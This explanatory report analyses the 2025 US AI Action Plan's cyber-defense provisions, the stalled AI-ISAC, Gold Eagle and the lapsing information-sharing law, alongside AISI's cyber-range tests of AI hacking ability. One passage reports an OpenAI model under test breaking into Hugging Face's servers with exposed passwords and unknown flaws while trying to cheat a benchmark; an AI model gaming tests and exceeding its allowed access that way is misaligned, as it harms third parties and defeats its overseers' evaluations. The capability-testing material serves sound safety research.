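# National plans to use AI for cyber defense: the 2025 US AI Action Plan and its allied counterparts

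## What problem are the plans meant to solve?

The US and allied plans all respond to the worry that AI makes it much quicker to find and use flaws in ordinary software, when many organizations that run essential services were already slow to fix them. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the AI Action Plan), part of which covers cyber defense. The administration wanted the operators of critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications) to defend themselves with AI and to exchange warnings about AI threats through a new center. Since then the United States has added a cyber strategy, an executive order and Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The United Kingdom and other American allies have also begun programs.

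Five government bodies recur in these programs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, helps infrastructure operators protect their networks and warns them about software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, now also judges which AI models are unusually good at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organizations on security and helps them through serious attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), in Britain's science and technology department, tests advanced AI models for the government. CAISI and AISI sometimes work together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026)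 measured, among other things, how often the Chinese model Kimi K3 could turn a given software flaw into a working attack.

### One flaw, from discovery to the hospital

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is the method or code that uses the flaw, and a patch is the update that removes it. For example, a small hospital might have a vulnerability in the program its staff use to share documents.

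The flaw may sit in the code for years before anyone notices. A security researcher who finds it will usually report it privately to the developers and give them some time to fix it before the public hears of it, but a criminal gang will not report it. AI speeds up the search for both, since they search in the same way. Defenders already use it heavily. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He also said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

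The next step is building an exploit, where AI mostly helps the attacker. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can use AI to build exploits for newly discovered vulnerabilities within minutes. Defenders have less use for exploits, except to prove to a developer that a flaw is real.

Meanwhile the developers write a patch with help from AI, test it and publish it. Once it is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, which remains in every copy that hasn't been updated.

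The hospital still has to install the patch. Someone there has to hear about it, work out which machines run the faulty program, check that the update does not break anything the wards depend on, and find a time when the system can go down. AI can do some of this, such as listing the affected machines, but it can do little to make the downtime easier to schedule.

Something close to this happened in 2025 with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. At least two groups of attackers exploited a SharePoint flaw before a patch existed, and three more did so after the patches shipped in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. One financially motivated group used the flaws to plant ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

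### Why installation is the slow step

Google's threat analysts track the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to -1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at -7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released. The average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and most are never exploited.

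Quick patching would not have helped the first victims of such a flaw, but it can protect those the attackers have not yet reached. Organizations have a poor record of patching quickly, though. In the 2026 edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly study of security breaches, the exploitation of vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of incidents and stolen passwords for 13%, and organizations had fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). "There are often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time," Verizon's researchers wrote. The median organization faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, and the average time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, according to *Security Stagflation*, an essay from the nonprofit Center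 for Internet Security.

If those 43 days start roughly when the patch comes out, the typical exploited flaw stays open to attack for about seven weeks. This estimate is crude because it combines two different datasets, but six of the seven weeks fall after the patch exists, and finding bugs faster would not shorten them.

AI does not account for all of this. Verizon's researchers blamed the growing inability to keep up with patching more than AI-assisted exploitation, though they expected newer models to make things worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Google's figure of -7 days is for 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

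Patches stall for several reasons, according to Cybersecurity Dive's reporting on Gold Eagle. Some commercial vendors fix the wrong things first. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) in commercial products, and many of these volunteers cannot keep up. Programs contain other programs, often several layers deep, so a company may not know that it runs the faulty component. Infrastructure operators often lack information about how a given flaw would affect them. Some industrial equipment is so specialized that its owner cannot patch it and has to reduce the risk another way.

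*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, concludes that AI agents may exploit partly patched systems faster and more cheaply than standard benchmarks suggest. In RAND's tests, one AI model continued from where a different model had left off inside a target system, which saved time and money.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must get through without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security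 firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders left no weak route for the model to find.

AISI reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an unrelated technical fault ended its other run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The best single run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen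 in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the test's conditions, which matter a good deal. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. Internet access was off. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

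Of these, the missing security team is probably the biggest gap between the test and a real attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives some idea of its size. The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into networks but no better at going unnoticed. It averaged 100% on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 52% on evasion, against 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The foothold that AISI gave away by mistake may explain part of the difference, and the two groups may mean different things by "hardened".

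The result is still significant. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its own scale, and AISI said its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that tier by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A small hospital's network is unlikely to be as well built as Zero Energy. $168 also buys very little of a human expert's time. On the day AISI published, Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organization.

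### The offense-defense balance, and tilting it

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, with a given level of technology. People who study AI and security disagree about whether AI shifts the balance toward attackers or defenders.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favors attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Martin (2026) reported his argument in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker who lets an AI agent loose on a hospital's document server loses little if the agent blunders. If the hospital lets an agent change settings on the same server, it may disrupt its own wards, so it needs approvals,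 tests and someone to answer for mistakes.

The opposing argument is that defenders can look for flaws first. A software maker can search its own source code before release, and one good patch removes a flaw for every attacker at once, wherever the patch is installed. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) describes an August 2026 open letter in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called the present a "defenders' window", a period in which AI could clear out flaws that had built up for years. Early figures supported this optimism. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and as late as September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked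 rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

Both arguments can be right about different defenders, and the plans are mostly about the gap between those defenders. A large cloud company finds its own flaws, writes the patches and installs them on its own machines, so AI may well make it safer. An organization that only installs what others send it gets the benefit late, and until then it faces attackers with better tools.

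Tilting means deliberately giving defenders an advantage from AI that attackers do not get equally or as soon. For example, a government could arrange for a water company to search its own systems for weaknesses with the strongest AI model some months before criminals can get one as good. This would tilt the balance toward the company for those months. Paying for better backups at the company is also worth doing, but it strengthens defense without tilting the balance.

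Defenders have only a limited number of months to prepare because of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their makers can't control who uses them or enforce safeguards. AISI sees the lag between open models and the strongest closed ones as time to prepare, The Decoder reported. In tests during 2025, open models trailed by 6 to 10 months. A later round found a lag of about four months, according to The Decoder, though AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that closed models made in April 2026. A hospital that takes 43 days to install a patch would use more than a third of a four-month lag to fix one flaw.

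### Who falls behind, and why the market may not help

Rural hospitals and local utilities are the usual concern because they face the same attackers as everyone else with much less money. A small water company may have one person to manage all its computers, and its control equipment may be decades old. Otto reported that the signatories of the August letter asked governments to fund protection for essential services that lack staff or budget. Many of the signatories sell what that money would buy, which is a reason to check their estimates but doesn't show that they are wrong. The NCSC, which has nothing to sell, made a similar complaint in November, warning in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure would come within two years.

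An economist would expect the market to provide too little cyber defense. A hospital that delays a security upgrade keeps all the savings, but if an attack shuts its emergency room, it shares the harm with patients who have to be driven to the next county. Software makers can leave their customers to bear much of the cost of flaws in their products. A company that warns others about an attack helps its competitors and may embarrass itself.

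The market for bug reports is also under strain. AI has made reports easy to produce, but the time people have to check them and fix the bugs has hardly grown. CIS compares this to stagflation, in which prices rise while output stagnates, and cites bug-reporting programs that closed because of the backlog, including one for the data-transfer tool cURL.

Some experts doubt that this calls for new government structures. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing "a great job" of coordinating fixes and that the government did not need to step in. He was objecting to Gold Eagle, though, and went on to call for the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with operators. Companies may well find and sort flaws without public help, but few have much to gain from installing the fix on an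 old machine in a town of 3,000 people.

### Two aims that plans often mix

AI for defense means using AI to protect ordinary systems. In one small example, AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its research platform. AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems, including one in its cloud environment that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

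The security of AI means protecting AI systems from attack, including the models, the data behind them and the machines they run on. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under test used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while looking for a way to cheat on a benchmark. A government can spend heavily on preventing such break-ins without making the hospital's document server any safer.

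## What does the 2025 US AI Action Plan say about cyber defense?

Cyber defense takes up less than two pages of the AI Action Plan. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Pillar II deals mostly with data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and the workers to build them. Its last three headings cover the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, "secure-by-design" AI and the response to incidents involving AI. The White House recommended eight actions under these headings, out of more than 90 that the law firm Latham & Watkins counted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House praised AI as a tool for defenders, but most of the eight actions protect AI systems themselves, and none clearly gives a hospital or a water company a defensive tool.

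### The three passages

As AI systems get better at writing software, the White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), "their utility as tools of both cyber offense and defense will expand." It said strong defenses are especially important for owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money. It added that AI systems can be "excellent defensive tools" and that owners who keep adopting them "can stay ahead of emerging threats."

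The plan also recognizes that an operator that uses AI gives attackers a new target. They might corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or feed the finished model an input designed to make it err (an adversarial example). The White House therefore wanted all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" to be secure by design, meaning that its makers build security in from the start. It also wanted these systems to detect shifts in their own performance and warn of tampering. The White House did not define "safety-critical", as CyberScoop pointed out in *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025).

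The secure-by-design passage covers AI that the government relies on, particularly for national security. The incident-response passage calls for agencies and companies to prepare for AI system failures, to minimize disruption to essential services.

### The eight actions

The first action would set up the AI-ISAC, a new information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for all critical infrastructure sectors. Organizations in one sector use an ISAC to exchange warnings about threats. For example, a bank that sees a new kind of attack can send the technical details to the finance ISAC, which passes them to other banks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector.

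The plan assigns most of the other actions to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (which coordinates the intelligence agencies) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The first three actions in the table come from the plan's passage on critical infrastructure, the next two from the passage on secure-by-design AI and the last three from the passage on incident response.

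| Recommended action | Lead | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Establish an AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Unclear |
| Issue and maintain guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | Flaws in AI systems, perhaps also attacks that use AI |
| Ensure that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies | None named | Flaws in AI systems |
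| Continue to refine the Defense Department's AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Defense Department, with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The department's own AI |
| Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with the Defense Department and CAISI | The intelligence agencies' own AI |
| Partner with industry to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Incidents involving AI, perhaps also AI tools for responders |
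| Modify CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks to take account of AI systems | None named, though the playbooks belong to CISA | AI systems in federal agencies |
| Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with four White House offices | Flaws in AI systems |

None of the eight actions has a deadline or a budget. An outsider could easily check four of them: whether DHS had established the AI-ISAC, whether it had issued its guidance, whether the intelligence agencies had published their standard, and whether CISA had modified its playbooks. Three of these four fall to DHS or its agency CISA. The other actions use the verbs "ensure", "continue to refine", "partner" and "encourage", and an agency could claim to have done any of these after a few meetings.

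### Would any of them help a defender use AI?

Five of the eight actions clearly concern the security of AI. The Defense Department's frameworks and the intelligence agencies' standard apply to the AI those bodies use. CISA's playbooks set out how federal agencies should handle incidents and vulnerabilities, and the revised versions would require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI where appropriate. The two actions on sharing "AI vulnerabilities" cover flaws in AI products, not the ordinary software flaws found with AI that Gold Eagle now handles.

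The other three are harder to classify. Cybersecurity Dive took the DHS guidance to cover "countering hackers' use of AI in their attacks" as well as flaws in AI systems, which is consistent with the word "threats". Advice about attackers who use AI could be useful to a hospital, but it would not give the hospital any AI of its own.

The action on incident response teams comes closest to using AI for defense. It would have NIST ensure that the teams' technical capabilities include AI, such as in "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. This could mean equipment for investigating a hacked AI system, or AI tools for investigating any break-in, which would help a small hospital with no experts of its own. The first meaning fits better because the passage's introduction is about AI systems failing, and CyberScoop also understood the action as adding AI-specific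 guidance to response plans.

The plan's recommended actions do not match its praise for AI as a defensive tool. Staying ahead of threats, as the plan describes it, depends on operators adopting AI tools, but no action tells an agency to buy, build, test or lend such tools, or to help an operator choose one. The actions also would not get a patch installed sooner on an ordinary server. Some early commentary missed this. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Tews, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, says the plan recommends that operators use AI to reduce vulnerabilities and respond quickly to attacks. The White House expressed that hope but did not include it among the recommended actions.

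The White House may have expected the market to handle adoption, which is reasonable for a large bank but less convincing for the owners with "limited financial resources" whom it singled out. CyberScoop noted that the plan did not explain how those owners would pay for AI defenses or maintain them. In Pillar I, the White House did treat slow adoption as a problem for government. That section describes healthcare as especially slow to take up AI and recommends test sites where companies can try AI tools, along with NIST-led work on standards in healthcare, energy and agriculture. These measures might lead a hospital to use more AI, but none of them mentions cyber defense.

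### What is "AI-security threat information"?

The AI-ISAC is the most concrete of the eight promises, though it has the least clear subject. The White House wanted it to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence", which could mean information about threats to AI systems or about any threat involving AI.

If someone poisoned the data behind a model that a water company uses to detect leaks, the AI-ISAC would cover it under either reading. But the AI-ISAC would not cover a criminal gang using an AI agent to write an exploit for the document server of a hospital that uses no AI, if the narrow reading is right. The second case is much closer to what worried officials in 2026.

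Early readers disagreed about which threats the AI-ISAC is meant to address. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes its purpose narrowly, as countering threats such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks on AI systems used in critical infrastructure. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes it more broadly, as improving visibility into "AI-related cyber threats". Tews wrote of "AI-specific cyber threats", which could fit either reading.

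The text slightly favors the narrow reading. The paragraph just before the action is about attacks on AI systems, and the two actions after it refer to "AI-specific vulnerabilities" and "AI vulnerabilities". But the passage opens with AI as a tool of offense, and a center for every critical infrastructure sector would have fairly little to cover if it ignored most of the computers in those sectors.

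Earlier DHS guidelines were clearer. According to IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, they sorted the risks into three categories, one of which was "attacks using AI". If the White House had used that phrase, or explicitly excluded such attacks, it would be clear whether the plan covers them.

A narrow AI-ISAC would mostly interest AI developers and the larger operators that run AI systems, so a rural hospital would have little reason to join. A broad one would overlap with the existing ISACs, which already share warnings about attacks on ordinary software, whether or not the attacker used AI. DHS would then have to explain what the new center adds.

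### The programs that a June 2025 order removed

Seven weeks before the plan came out, the administration canceled two programs that would have done what the praise implies. President Biden had ordered both in Executive Order 14144, days before he left office in January 2025.

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025) required the Energy Department to launch a pilot program on using AI to defend critical infrastructure in the energy sector, working with private operators where appropriate. The pilot could include finding vulnerabilities, managing patches automatically and spotting malicious activity in office computers and the systems that control physical equipment. The department had to launch the pilot within 180 days of the end of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and to assess the results. The order also gave the Defense Department 270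 days, until mid-October 2025, to establish a program that used advanced AI models for cyber defense.

On 6 June 2025, President Trump replaced this section with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The new section kept, almost word for word, a sentence about AI's potential to transform cyber defense. It dropped the energy pilot, the Defense Department program and a list of research priorities. Two duties remained, both due by 1 November 2025. Several agencies had to open their existing cyber defense datasets to academic researchers as far as possible, which helps defense indirectly. The Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence had to add flaws in AI software to their normal processes for managing vulnerabilities.

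Nobody can know how well the canceled programs would have worked, and a pilot in one sector would not have helped most utilities. Still, automatic patch management for energy companies addresses the bottleneck in cyber defense more directly than any of the plan's eight actions.

The last action in the table also relates to the June order, Executive Order 14306. The White House asked the Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "encourage" the sharing of AI vulnerability information as part of carrying out that order. The three already had a related duty under the order, with a deadline, and the plan did not set a new deadline.

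### Cyber items elsewhere in the plan

Several other parts of the plan cover cybersecurity, again mainly the security of AI. In Pillar I, the White House asked the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers to protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders. It also recommended a DARPA program to make AI systems more robust against attack, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, among other things.

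Pillar II of the plan calls for new technical standards so that data centers running AI for the military and intelligence agencies can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The section on building data centers more quickly adds that the equipment for American AI should contain no hardware or software from foreign adversaries.

Protecting developers from theft could affect the balance between attackers and defenders, although the White House presented it as a matter of American leadership. If a foreign intelligence service steals the strongest model, defenders lose any head start they had with it. Even when the model stays secure, defenders need to be given access to it to benefit.

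Pillar III has the most important of these items. The White House recommended that CAISI lead testing of frontier models (the most capable ones) for national security risks, including cyberattacks. It reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also test adversaries' models for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses, and agencies would try to hire leading AI researchers to do this work.

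The preview argument is close to the idea of tilting, since learning about a model early would give the government time to prepare the likely victims. But the recommended actions end with the testing. They do not include having CAISI warn a water company, for example, about what it finds, or arrange for the company to use the model first.

In Pillar I, the White House also wanted the government to encourage open-weight models, and asked the Commerce Department to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. A small company could run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, which is an advantage for security work, but criminals can download the same model. The section on open models discusses innovation, research and American influence abroad, and does not mention misuse by hackers.

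### What legal force the plan has

The plan is not formally binding and does not itself require federal agencies or companies to do anything specific, according to Latham & Watkins. The January 2025 executive order that directed the president's advisers to write a plan did not oblige any agency to carry it out.

The plan's recommendations take effect only when agencies act on them. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House, described it in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* as a list of steps that agencies could take "with existing funding and statutory authorities" over one to three years. The plan is now in its second year, so some of the slower items are not yet late. Anything that needs new powers or money has to go through Congress, and the American Action Forum argued in *The AI Action Plan* that the plan's influence would be limited without federal legislation.

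The plan still matters because the president can fire the heads of DHS and the Defense Department at will, so they have good reason to do what the White House publicly asks of them. But an agency can easily put off a vague request with no deadline, especially if it is short of staff.

An executive order is stronger because it binds the agencies it addresses. President Trump signed three on the day the plan came out. According to CSET, they covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI and the removal of ideological bias from AI that the government buys. The orders set deadlines, such as 90 days for the Commerce Department to set up the export program and 120 days for the White House budget office to write guidance on bias. None of the three dealt with cyber defense, although proposals for the export program had to include measures to secure the AI systems in them.

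Even Executive Order 14306 depends on Congress providing the money, and it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A hospital, for example, could not have sued if DHS had missed the November deadline.

### First reactions

Supporters mostly welcomed the attention to security. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the plan "unequivocally establishes cybersecurity as a foundational priority", though the plan gives the subject less than two pages. The institute added that the result would depend on follow-through. Tews called the plan "a smart step toward resilience". Dave Gerry, the chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, told SecureWorld that the AI-ISAC and the secure-by-design work showed that the government understood the role of cybersecurity. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, liked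 the light regulation. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told CyberScoop that the plan's approach was to identify where government could help and otherwise keep it out of the way.

Others wanted firmer central direction. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the lack of a "dedicated pillar for security and trust" was "a fundamental blind spot". Chad Cragle, security chief at Deepwatch, told SecureWorld that the country needed a single cybersecurity framework to replace changing state rules, as well as "real consequences" for attacks on critical infrastructure. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, saw some good in the plan's attention to AI security but found the plan "highly unbalanced" toward promoting the technology.

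Under Biden, CISA persuaded technology companies to sign secure-by-design principles, which some critics dismissed as a "pinky promise" because they were voluntary. The Trump administration kept the phrase "secure by design" but added no penalty. CyberScoop wrote that the administration's general dislike of regulation could make it harder to get companies to build more secure AI. The White House also set no deadlines for its own agencies. It could argue that rules written in mid-2025 would now be outdated because the models have changed so much, but that would not explain the missing deadlines.

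Cybersecurity Dive questioned whether CISA could take on something like the AI-ISAC after the agency's layoffs. Venky Raju, a technology executive at the security company ColorTokens, warned in SecureWorld's article that attackers' AI tools would find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could patch them. ColorTokens sells products that limit how far an intruder can spread, so Raju had a commercial interest in giving this warning, but by late 2026 British officials had a similar worry.

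## What happened to the AI-ISAC and the plan's other promises?

According to the public record in early December 2026, the AI-ISAC still does not appear to exist, more than 16 months after the White House called for it. The last detailed official account of it dates from February, when a draft memo was still circulating among agencies. Agencies have visibly done part of two of the plan's seven other cyber actions, and the status of the rest is unclear. The law that protects companies when they share warnings has lapsed twice and will expire again on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

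### How an ISAC works

Most members of an ISAC are organizations that run one sector's essential systems, such as banks or water companies. If a hospital discovers an intruder on its document server, its staff can send the healthcare ISAC technical traces of the attack, such as the internet addresses the intruder used and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. The ISAC's analysts compare these with other reports and warn the other members, who can block the addresses and search their own machines for the file.

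The centers also exchange warnings with the government and, through a National Council of ISACs, with each other. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* says that the technology industry's center already has forums where members discuss AI threats, and that each center can tailor its advice because the same threat affects each sector differently.

The hospital's report might contain patients' names. The 2015 information-sharing law requires the sender to first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The ISAC can also leave out the hospital's name when it passes the warning on.

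Companies still hesitate to share threat information. Data from a break-in often includes personal or proprietary information, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), so a company that shares it may fear lawsuits or penalties from regulators. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that staff cuts at CISA and doubts about its future had also made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

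### What a center for AI would add

The plan's wording suggests a center that serves operators in every sector, but by February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive was describing one for the AI industry. AI companies would exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then quickly alert businesses and infrastructure operators to dangers such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

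This second version would probably be more useful, because AI developers can see some attacks that nobody else can. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described an attack in which humans only set strategy and supervised (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic caught it by monitoring its own systems. A victim of such an attack might see only an ordinary intrusion.

AI is also not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the federal government recognizes. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add it, with CISA as the lead agency. Organizations in a designated sector can get federal help, often free, including incident response and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to get this status one day, but that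 agencies would fight over which of them should lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI security under Trump.

The IT-ISAC argues that the country doesn't need a new center. It calls AI one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. If the government knows something about AI threats, it can already tell the existing centers. The IT-ISAC has an interest in opposing a new center, which could compete with it for members. Its argument is still good for attacks on ordinary software, which the existing centers already cover. It is weaker for misuse that only a model's developer can see, although developers could join an existing ISAC.

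One existing center has since begun work closer to the defensive use of AI praised in the plan. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The partners will explore how AI can help those governments and infrastructure organizations defend themselves.

In January 2025, six months before the plan, CISA (2025) had already released a playbook that set out voluntary ways for companies and agencies to share information about threats to AI systems.

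### From the plan to a draft memo

Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the most informative update on the AI-ISAC at an industry conference on 3 February 2026. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen told reporters that the center was "a pre-decisional memo right now" and that officials were weighing a couple of options. He knew of no launch date. He said the main question was how to balance leadership between government and industry.

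Andersen wanted to avoid a government body that duplicated industry's efforts instead of coordinating with them, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. Cybersecurity Dive reported a similar worry that companies might later set up "a separate, parallel group" if the government got the center wrong.

Six months later, in August, a group of AI companies led by Nvidia, the Open Secure AI Alliance, said it planned a threat-sharing body of its own, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). The government had still not set up the AI-ISAC, though that delay may not have prompted the companies' plan.

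The White House had meanwhile put its effort into other bodies. In July it launched Gold Eagle, which Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described as a formal way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities. An AI-ISAC would bring together roughly the same organizations, but it would also pass on news of attacks, while Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. The day after the launch, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, still argued for a new center to combine intelligence on AI threats. Two weeks later, Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had veered from the plan.

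A White House AI task force then took on more of the same work in the fall. It set up subcommittees to coordinate with infrastructure operators and handle incident reporting, among other tasks. CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with operators without CISA.

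The administration may have concluded that these bodies make the AI-ISAC unnecessary, but it does not appear to have said so publicly. The plan still assigns the AI-ISAC to DHS.

### The law that makes sharing safer

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government for cybersecurity purposes. Cyber threat indicators are technical traces like the ones the hospital sent to its ISAC. Defensive measures are ways to stop an attack, such as a rule that blocks the intruder's addresses. The law has the same initials as CISA, the agency Congress created in 2018, but the two are not directly linked.

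A company that follows the law's rules is protected from lawsuits over what it shares. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that the law offers protection from regulatory enforcement, and from antitrust claims when competitors work together on security. Journalists and rivals cannot use freedom-of-information requests to get the material from the government. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the law also has safeguards so that a company does not lose its legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court, when it shares a document with officials.

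Much of what the White House has promised depends on this law. CNAS wrote in March 2026 that the administration relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation the law makes possible, including for the AI-ISAC. According to The Record, an official said the law also makes Gold Eagle possible. Even so, Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether their work with Gold Eagle qualified for protection and to seek other safeguards, such as contracts, in case the law expired.

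The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term. Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. The law then lapsed for a few days until President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That extension ran until 30 September 2026 and changed only the law's expiry date. In September, Congress extended the law again, to 11 December, in a short-term funding bill.

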